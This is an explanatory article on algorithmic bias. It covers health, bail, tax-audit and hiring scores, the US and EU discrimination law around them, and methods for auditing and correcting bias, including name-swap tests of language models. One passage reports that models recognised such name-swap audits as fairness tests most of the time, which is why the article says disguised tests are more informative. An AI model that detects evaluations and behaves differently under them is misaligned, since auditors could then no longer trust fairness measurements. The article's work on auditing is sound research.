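If the target is the right one, an accurate score directs help to people who need it and scrutiny to people who warrant it. In the health study, choosing patients by their predicted chronic conditions would have brought more Black patients into the programme without any rule about race. Making that score less accurate would give some of the places to healthier people, and a less accurate audit model would lead to audits of more honest taxpayers.

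The people at greatest risk aren't always the ones who would benefit most from help. Narayanan imagines two students who are both likely to drop out of college, one because they are struggling with the work and the other to run a start-up. Tutoring would help the first much more than the second, even if a model correctly gives them the same score.

Better prediction also costs money that an organisation could spend on help. Suppose a university has £100,000 and tutoring costs £1,000 per student. If it spends £30,000 on a model and 80% of the students the model picks need tutoring, it can tutor 70 students, 56 of whom need it. If it uses a free rule and 65% of the students the rule picks need tutoring, it can tutor 100 students, 65 of whom need it. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving the predictions.

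Critics of a score also have to consider what would replace it. Narayanan quotes a 2018 study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated using an algorithm's predictions to decide whom to release. Compared with judges' decisions, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could have achieved either gain while also reducing racial disparities. Teachers' forecasts have faults too. Ofqual cites 2011 figures for 332,300 students, in which teachers' estimates implied that 77% would get at least a C in GCSE English, an exam usually taken at 16, but only 65% did.

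People are not necessarily fairer than models. Even an unbiased score can lead to unequal outcomes, because judges decide how to use it and may not all use it in the same way. When Kentucky introduced a risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Research that Narayanan cites attributes this to judges in mostly white rural counties relaxing their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

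An algorithm could also make better predictions than judges and still not be good enough to justify jailing anyone. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. As Narayanan reports, the answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Survey answers are a rough basis for policy, but a court has to put some value on liberty before it can choose a risk threshold for detention.

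### Do fairness measures ask the wrong question?

Narayanan, a co-author of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes writing it as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He now thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error. Outcomes for people depend on the whole organisation that makes the decision, including its rules, staff and the chances it gives them to appeal. The statistics of a score are only loosely related to those outcomes.

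His main example is software for screening job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool, Retorio, found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

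A tool that doesn't work can pass a bias audit. Suppose a program picks a random 20% of applicants for interview. It selects men and women at the same rate, and rejects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. It is fair by the usual measures, but it wastes applicants' and employers' time. Narayanan says that making people perform for such a machine is demeaning, and that this mostly happens to applicants for low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres. That pattern doesn't show up when each system is measured separately.

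He also argues that many people need a way to challenge a decision more than they need equal error rates. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to falsely accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Spreading the false accusations more evenly between groups would not have helped someone who could not appeal. Organisations are often reluctant to offer appeals because appeals require staff, and saving on staff is one of the main reasons to automate.

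The A-level case supports him. Ofqual checked whether its process treated groups differently and found no evidence of bias. The public rejected the grades anyway, partly because students had no chance to show what they could do.

The health score is a good counterexample, because a comparison between racial groups exposed its faulty target. Replacing that target would also help White patients who were sick but had low costs. Narayanan accepts that public pressure over discrimination has had some successes, including Amazon's decision to scrap its hiring tool. The book he co-wrote treats fairness measures as diagnostics that can reveal a problem, not as constraints that a system must satisfy. That seems right, since a large gap between groups is a reason to investigate, but a system can still be unacceptable when the gap is small.

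Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies" as a whole instead of searching for the right measure. One task is to make organisations state and discuss their goals before a programmer turns them into a fit criterion. He says that using algorithms to allocate donated organs shifted priorities towards maximizing total benefit, apparently with little public debate. His approach is harder than an audit, which can be done with a table of scores and outcomes, because it requires agreement on goals and evidence about how people behave.

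### Is accuracy a defence in law?

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of employment discrimination. One is *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Employers generally cannot defend it by citing accurate statistics about the group. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a Los Angeles employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension plan, even though women live longer on average.

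*Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court established the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements excluded more Black people than white people and were not significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company.

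The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that Congress wrote into the law in 1991:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

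Accuracy matters at the second step only if the score is accurate about something the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, calls this the "evergreen" question about any screening device. A model that perfectly predicts whom managers used to hire doesn't meet that test, because the managers may have chosen badly. A model that predicts sales might meet it for a sales job.

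Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), one way an employer can prove the connection between a test and the job is to collect data showing that test scores correlate significantly with important parts of the work.

The third step is particularly relevant to learned models, because developers can often build several that are about equally accurate but select different people. A worker could argue that the employer should have used one with a smaller gap between groups.

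### The American government's change of position

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch from within the Justice Department, told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The office argues mainly that the guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

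The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. It would change each of the three steps:

| Step | The memo's position |
|---|---|
| Cause | The worker must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap |
| Business necessity | The practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and tests are presumed to be job-related |
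| Alternative | It must work equally well, including on cost, and the worker loses if this is reasonably debatable |

On this reading, an employer could defend almost any hiring score that is plausibly connected to the job, without studying whether it predicts performance. The employer could also reject an alternative model just because it was slightly less accurate or cost more. The memo also treats neutral changes as intentional discrimination if they are meant to alter the racial balance, so a company that changed its model to narrow a racial gap might be sued by people who lost out.

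Several Supreme Court decisions support the concern about quotas. But the memo's focus on intent is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse a practice with no real connection to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that Duke Power's history of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination, whatever the lower courts found. That may be true of Duke Power, but the Supreme Court based its ruling on the consequences of the tests.

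The memo does not change Title VII or the courts' earlier rulings, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* notes that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. It affects the federal government more. A 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate-impact theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The article also reports that the memo makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

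The Education Department then dropped its own disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). The agency also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

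### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American lawsuit over hiring algorithms is against Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. Derek Mobley filed it in 2023, after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software. The plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. In 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

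On June 22, 2026, Lin mostly denied Workday's request to dismiss recent additions to the case, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants who live elsewhere, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software rejects people based on "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

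Workday says the allegations are false, its tools don't make hiring decisions, and they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The last point would matter in a case about disparate treatment, but it doesn't settle a claim of disparate impact, which is about neutral criteria. For example, a gap in someone's employment history might help predict how long they will stay in a job, but it might also be the result of an illness.

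Lin's rulings concern which claims can go ahead, not whether the software discriminates. The Justice Department's memo would not directly affect the age claims even if the courts adopted its view, because those claims fall under a different law that the Office of Legal Counsel explicitly declined to address.

### European law

In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats, the European Union's highest court considered whether insurers could keep using sex to set prices where it accurately predicted risk. A 2004 directive banned insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let member states make exceptions where reliable actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court ruled that an exception with no end date was incompatible with the directive's goal of equal treatment, and ended the exception from 21 December 2012.

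Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of men and women, and the men cost an average of €600 a year and the women €400. If it has no other information, it must now charge everyone €500. Women pay €100 more than their expected cost and men pay €100 less, so a critic could call the new price unfair to women. The court did not dispute that the old prices reflected real differences in risk. It treated men and women as in comparable situations because the directive did.

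The ruling does not stop insurers from using characteristics that are correlated with sex. European Commission guidance allows them to consider a car's engine size, for example, if it affects the risk independently of sex. More generally, EU law permits a neutral rule that disadvantages one sex or ethnic group if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A model's accuracy can help a company show that the model is appropriate, but the company must also show that it could not reasonably achieve the same aim with less harm.

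The EU's AI Act adds rules about data for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

These requirements alone would not catch every problem, because the university's first-year marks could be complete, correct and representative and still be a poor measure of what students from underfunded schools would achieve by graduation. But the Act also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who wrote down "medical costs represent illness" would at least have given a reviewer an assumption to question.

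The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

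## How is this kind of bias detected?

A check on held-out records can't reveal a fault that those records share with the training data, and it can favour the worse model. In the university example, students from poorly funded schools lost five points in their first year and made them up later. A model that perfectly predicted first-year marks would have no error on held-out first-year marks, while one that perfectly predicted final marks would be five points too high for every student from a poorly funded school. A developer who relied on this comparison would reject the second model, even though the university needs to predict final marks.

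To find the fault, an auditor needs information that this check leaves out, such as which group each student belongs to or a better record of how the students did.

### Errors by group

The simplest audit calculates error rates separately for each group. In *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter on models for public policy, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani warn against comparing raw counts. If a court wrongly jails twice as many people from group A as from group B, group A may be twice as large. They also caution that some error rates mean little when resources are very limited. If a programme has 100 places and 1,000 people need help, it will miss at least 90% of them, however good the model is.

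Error rates measured on small groups are very uncertain. If a model is wrong about 10 of the 50 people in a group, its error rate is 20%, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 11 percentage points. The model's long-run error rate for such people could plausibly be from 9% to 31%. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

A comparison between groups is less certain than either group's own error rate. If the error rate is 20% in one group of 50 people and 30% in another, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 17 points, so chance could easily explain it. False negative rates are even less certain because they are calculated only from the people for whom the outcome occurs. If 10 of the 50 people in a group reoffend and the model misses two of them, the false negative rate is 20%, with a margin of error of roughly 25 points.

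An auditor who compares many groups will also find some gaps by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one gap will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, but that makes real gaps in small groups harder to find.

When a model predicts a number, the average error can hide a difference between groups. Predictions might always be off by one point for group A and ten points for group B, yet the average error could be zero in both if the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) therefore test whether the whole distribution of errors is the same in each group. If it isn't, they shuffle the group labels many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ as much as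 the real ones. In a trial on COVID-19 projections for American counties, they found race-based differences in the errors. They count a system as fair if the test finds no difference, which is too generous for small groups because the test can easily miss a real gap.

The error rates in an audit cover only the people in its records. Rodolfa and colleagues give the example of a program that drops records with "special characters" while loading data, which could remove people with accents in their names. The audit would then not measure how the model treats those people.

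### Comparing the score with a better outcome

Auditors who compare error rates by group still treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Researchers avoided this with the American health score by checking it against illness as well as cost. Other auditors can do the same if they can find an outcome closer to the real goal than the one the model was trained on. They compare how often that outcome occurs among people from different groups who have the same score.

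*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British system that could have benefited from such a check. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but it used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy for fraud, and these include honest mistakes. Investigations later found that the algorithm's errors varied with characteristics such as age and disability.

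Suppose a score like this flags 100 claims from each of two groups, and 50 in each group contain an inaccuracy, so the flags look equally reliable. Investigators then examine all 200 claims and find fraud in 30 from group A and 10 from group B. A flagged claim from group A is therefore three times as likely to be fraudulent as one from group B. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

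An auditor needs the better outcome measure only for a random sample of people within each group and score range. If investigators examine only the claims they already find suspicious, the audit will have a selective-labels problem.

### When the audit's labels are wrong

The better outcome used to check for bias can also be flawed. In medical imaging, for example, models learn to outline things such as tumours or bones, and auditors compare the results with reference outlines. Experts' outlines are expensive, so many datasets also include outlines drawn by software. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found that judging a model against flawed reference outlines for breast scans gave a misleading measure of its bias. They call this the "biased ruler" effect.

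In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied the effect using photographs of faces for which they had correct outlines. They shrank some of the women's outlines, left the men's alone and trained models on the result. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, the gap in accuracy between men and women was 11.4 points measured against the flawed outlines but 5.5 measured against the correct ones. When they shrank three quarters, the gap fell to 10.0 points against the flawed outlines but rose to 17.0 against the correct ones. An auditor with only the flawed outlines would have thought the second model was fairer.

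In a simplified example, a correct outline covers 100 units of area and a shrunken one covers 80. Accuracy is the area shared by the model's outline and the label, divided by the total area they cover together. A model that draws every outline correctly scores 80% against a shrunken label, so if half of the women's labels are shrunken, its measured accuracy for women is 90%. If three quarters of the labels are shrunken and the model learns to draw shrunken outlines, its measured accuracy rises to 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 80% = 95%, but its true accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

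Flawed labels can also exaggerate a gap. When the researchers enlarged half of one group's outlines instead of shrinking them, they measured a gap of 8.28 points, although the true gap was 1.65 points.

Machine-made labels can make a negligible gap between groups look statistically significant. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) compared one model's outlines of the neck bones and discs in 76 scans with two sets of labels. With experts' labels, none of 63 tests found a significant difference by sex, race or age. With labels from a similar model, 11 did, all for age, even though the age gap was smaller, at 0.6 points instead of 2.7. The two models had learned from some of the same expert labels and agreed so closely that scores hardly varied from scan to scan, which made even a tiny gap detectable. The paper recommends that every audit report the size of a gap as well as its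 significance, and state who or what produced the labels.

An auditor without correct labels can look for suspicious labels instead. Parikh and colleagues train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest and count the places where it confidently disagrees with the labels. In the face photographs, the disagreement rate stayed around 3% for men. For women, it rose from 3.1% when no outlines were shrunken to 9.3% when a quarter were and 15.0% when half were. The method became less reliable when all the women's outlines were shrunken, because the model had learned the error. Disagreements can also mean that one group's images are harder to outline, so someone still has to inspect the disagreements.

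### Does the score predict the wrong thing?

Psychologists who design a questionnaire for depression want to know that it doesn't mainly measure anxiety. They call this property discriminant validity. Coston turns the idea into a test for algorithms, which asks whether a score predicts the outcomes it is meant to predict better than something it is not meant to predict, such as race. It works as follows:

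1. The auditor chooses one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable one.
2. Using some of the records, the auditor converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome. This matters because a score trained to predict who will get above-average marks may contain a lot of information about race without looking like a probability of being white.
3. For each person in the remaining records, the auditor calculates the error of each probability and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted.
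4. The auditor averages the rank of the unacceptable outcome. With three acceptable outcomes, the average would be about 2.5 if the score predicted all four equally well.
5. The auditor shuffles the ranks within each person many times. The score passes if the shuffled average is rarely as high as the real one.

A pass is evidence that the score predicts the acceptable outcomes better. A fail is inconclusive, because the sample may just be too small.

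Coston applied the test to data from American law schools. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. Another model, trained to hide information about race, also failed.

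But base rates can still affect this test after the second step. In the law school data, 93% of students were white. A score made of random numbers would give every student a 93% probability of being white and about a 50% probability of above-median grades. The first prediction is closer to the truth for the 93% who are white, so for them the random score would seem to predict race better than it predicts first-year grades.

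The law school model remains a concern despite this objection because Coston also reports a measure that does not depend on how common each group is. Given one white and one non-white student, the model scored the white student higher 89% of the time. Given one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, it ranked them correctly only 63% of the time, although it was trained to predict those grades. The failure of the model trained to hide race is harder to interpret because its scores were only weakly correlated with race.

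Coston also tested COMPAS, the criminal risk score, using re-arrest as the acceptable outcome. The score narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a cutoff of 0.025. It also failed for whether a defendant was under 25. The base rate may partly explain this second failure, but the score separated younger from older defendants almost as well as it separated re-arrested defendants from the rest (69% of pairs compared with 70%).

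If a model keeps failing the test, Coston advises reconsidering the target and whether the task suits prediction at all before trying to adjust the model. A score could also pass the test by predicting arrests much better than it predicts race, yet still measure crime poorly because arrests themselves may be a poor measure of crime.

### When nobody recorded race

Many organisations don't know which groups people belong to. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts with the share of Black people in the population and updates the odds with each piece of information. If 12% of people are Black, the starting odds are 12 to 88. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, their surname is three times as common,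 and Black people are four times as likely to live in their neighbourhood. Multiplying the starting odds by 2 × 3 × 4 gives odds of 288 to 88, or a probability of 77%.

This calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, names and neighbourhoods are unrelated. The assumption is probably false, but the estimates were reasonably accurate when the researchers compared them with voter registration records from North Carolina, which include race.

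Even accurate probabilities can produce a wrong estimate of the gap. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 10,000 people each, and an auditor knows only the last row of this table and the share of Black residents.

| | Neighbourhood 1 (60% Black) | Neighbourhood 2 (10% Black) |
|---|---|---|
| Black people audited | 210 of 6,000 (3.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Other people audited | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
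| Everyone audited | 2.7% | 1.2% |

The true audit rates are 3.4% for Black people and 1.2% for others, a gap of 2.3 points. An auditor who assigns everyone their most likely race will treat everyone in neighbourhood 1 as Black and find a gap of only 1.5 points, because 4,000 of its residents are not Black. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines this kind of error in regressions and finds that estimates based on assigned race mix the effects of different groups. It recommends using such audits to look for problems, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

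Elzayn and colleagues used two other estimates. The first counts each person partly in both groups, so someone with a 60% probability of being Black counts as 0.6 of a Black taxpayer and 0.4 of a non-Black taxpayer. In the example, this gives a gap of only 0.8 points, because it assigns the same audit rate to Black and non-Black residents of a neighbourhood.

The second estimate measures how quickly the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black. Here the rate rises by 1.5 percentage points as the probability rises by 50, which implies a gap of 3 points between people with a probability of zero and people with a probability of one. People in neighbourhood 1 face more audits whatever their race, perhaps because they are poorer, so this estimate is too high.

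The true gap, 2.3 points, lies between the two. Elzayn and colleagues proved that it must (apart from sampling error, and if the probabilities are accurate) when two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, Black people are audited more often than others.
- Among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more often.

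If one condition holds and the other is reversed, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction, so an auditor can't assume that the truth is between them. Elzayn and colleagues checked the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to the North Carolina records. Both conditions held for taxpayers overall and for people who claimed the EITC, the tax credit for low- and middle-income workers. For people who did not claim it, the researchers could not confirm the second condition. Records from six other states gave similar results.

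The extra assumptions were worth making because a more cautious method, which allowed for every possibility consistent with the data, could not establish whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than other taxpayers.

### Changing only the name

In another kind of test, the auditor makes two copies of an application, changes only the name and compares the results. This requires neither a correct outcome nor the applicants' real groups. Economists have long sent such applications to employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers now run similar tests on large language models.

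Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone screening, using 24,024 pairs of profiles in which one applicant had a Black name and the other a White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave the same answer for both applicants in most pairs. But it invited only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured applicants with Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

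Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave well caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024, so the evidence for a general change over time is weak.

Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each written in 12 versions that varied the person's gender and ethnic group but kept the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the men's versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of this gap came from the adjectives, which differed between the versions, with men described by words such as "decisive" and women by words such as "empathetic". When the researchers used the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as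 a senior expert.

The two results don't contradict each other, since a model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them. But one task isn't enough to call a model biased for or against women. Small changes in a task can also affect the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

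In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons they had chosen in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results rule out a penalty against Black names in hiring rankings as large as the racial penalty an earlier study had reported for charitable aid, but they don't rule out a penalty of that size in lending or emergency care.

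Vohra and Ravikiran found that when a model ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, an effect comparable to or larger than any effect of race they measured. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

Language models can also recognize an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of the same application with different names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models ranked the four copies equal every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models are racially biased. When the applications also differed in quality, the models mentioned a test of fairness or bias only 2% of the time. A disguised test is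 more informative if each group gets equally strong applications.

Names are also a limited signal of race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out that a name also conveys social status and familiarity, so a test that changes only names can't separate those effects from the effect of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements of race, using 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Names produced little average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit statements often did. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. A model that passes a test with names could still treat people differently because of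 how they write.

Removing names from real applications does not solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the text of anonymized résumés still revealed applicants' demographic groups.

The method's main limitation is that it keeps everything else the same. If a hiring model marks down people with gaps in their employment history, and illness is a common cause of such gaps, two applications with the same gap will both be marked down, so comparing them won't reveal the disadvantage to people who have been ill. The American health score would have passed this kind of test because it did not use race. It would have given the same score to a Black and a White patient with identical insurance records, even though the Black patient was likely to be sicker.

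## How can the bias be corrected?

A gap between groups can have several causes, and a correction aimed at the wrong one may fail to fix the problem or make it worse. The table lists the main causes and the remedies that can address each one.

| Cause of the bias | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a poor stand-in for what matters | Predict a better target | Records of a better outcome |
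| The target is distorted and no better one is on file | Remove the inputs that carry the distortion, or replace them with relevant criteria | Knowledge of how the distortion arose |
| Outcomes exist only for people whom someone selected | Record outcomes for a random sample | Power to search, hire or lend at random |
| Past decisions favoured one group | Reweight the training records | Each person's group during training, and good reason to think the groups should have equal rates |
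| The fit criterion gives a small group little influence | Add a constraint or penalty, or train for the worst case | Reliable outcomes and, for most methods, each person's group during training |
| One threshold produces unequal error rates | Set a threshold for each group | Reliable outcomes, and each person's group at the time of the decision |
| Scores are too high or too low for some subgroups | Multicalibration | Reliable outcomes and enough people in each subgroup |
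| Turning scores into labels exaggerates a skew | Move the threshold or constrain the labels as a whole | A target share for each group |

Changing the target greatly reduced the bias in the American health score, and it is usually the best option when data on a better outcome exist. The other remedies matter most when there are no such data, or when the target is sound and the bias has another source.

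### Why deleting race or sex usually fails

Deleting race or sex from the inputs usually fails to correct the bias because other inputs carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this information "redundant encodings". Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call the bias that remains the redlining effect.

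Suppose a bank's managers approved 80% of white applicants and 40% of equally creditworthy Black applicants. Half of the applicants live in a postcode where 90% of applicants are Black, and the other half live in one where 10% are. A model that predicts approval from the postcode alone will give the first postcode a score of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44% and the second a score of 76%. Black applicants then have an average score of 47%, and white applicants 73%. About 26 points of the original 40-point gap remain, although the model has no data on race.

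Richer inputs, such as whole documents, reveal even more. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. The study turned the essays, letters, résumés and transcripts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole documents much as word embeddings represent words. Given one application from a man and one from a woman, a model using these embeddings identified which was which 99.6% of the time. After a language model replaced names, pronouns and other signs of gender with neutral wording, accuracy was still 81.3%.

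A developer could go further and delete every input that is strongly correlated with race or sex. Kamiran and Calders treat this as a baseline for better methods. Deleting these inputs can remove useful information, because an input may be correlated with sex and also relevant to the job.

### When removing an input improves the prediction

A better reason to delete an input is that the target is distorted and the input mainly helps the model predict the distortion. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that removing such an input can make the model better at predicting the true outcome, even though it becomes worse at predicting the recorded one.

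Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Here is a version with invented numbers. In each of two neighbourhoods, half the people have a 60% chance of committing an offence in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police catch 80% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second. The table shows what happens next year to people who were not arrested this year.

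| Neighbourhood | Commit an offence next year | Arrested next year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 35% | 28% |
| Lightly policed | 38% | 15% |

A clean record is stronger evidence of good behaviour where the police catch most offenders, so people with clean records in the heavily policed neighbourhood are slightly less likely to offend than those in the other neighbourhood. But they are almost twice as likely to be arrested, so a model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will wrongly rank them as the greater risk. A model without that input will give everyone with a clean record the same score, 21%. This score is too low for both neighbourhoods, but its squared error on actual offending is smaller than the first model's.

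Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for squared error, assuming that the prediction changes linearly with the input. If, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, an input's correlations with the recorded target and the true outcome have opposite signs, the model should leave it out. The same applies if the input has no correlation with the true outcome but still changes the predictions. If the target differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice that more information helps still holds.

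Nobody can calculate a correlation with an unrecorded outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests in an American county, but they had to simulate future offending. Whether neighbourhood helped or hurt the predictions depended on how they assumed it was related to crime. A developer has to defend such an assumption with knowledge of local policing.

Health records allowed a more direct test, because they include later illness as well as cost. The researchers used a synthetic version of the data from the study of the American health score and trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. For every possible size of the care programme, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it enrolled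 more Black patients, so even a hospital that could only predict costs would have done better by ignoring past costs.

### Replacing application text with a rubric

Isley and colleagues take this idea further by starting with no inputs and adding only the criteria that experts consider relevant, rather than looking for inputs to remove.

Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then made biased copies by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting an average of *b* points from women's, with some random variation. They trained models on the biased copies and looked at which applicants each model would put in the top 20%.

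To measure a model's bias, they changed the signs of gender in an application and recorded how much the predicted score moved. For a model that predicts the biased scores as well as its inputs allow, they proved that

bias = bias of a model trained on the true scores + 2b × Δ.

Δ is the average change in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the application is altered to look male instead of female. For the ordinary embeddings, Δ was 0.91 and the first term was −0.64, a small advantage for women. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91, so the male version of an application would score about 1.2 points higher than the female version. With b = 2.5, the model based on these embeddings put almost no women in the top 20%. If the inputs contained no trace of gender, Δ would be zero and the model could not pick up this kind of bias.

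The researchers worked with the admissions staff to write the rubric's 396 criteria, such as grades in microeconomics and the strength of a recommender's endorsement. A language model then scored every application on each criterion. Using these scores, a model could distinguish a man's application from a woman's only 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

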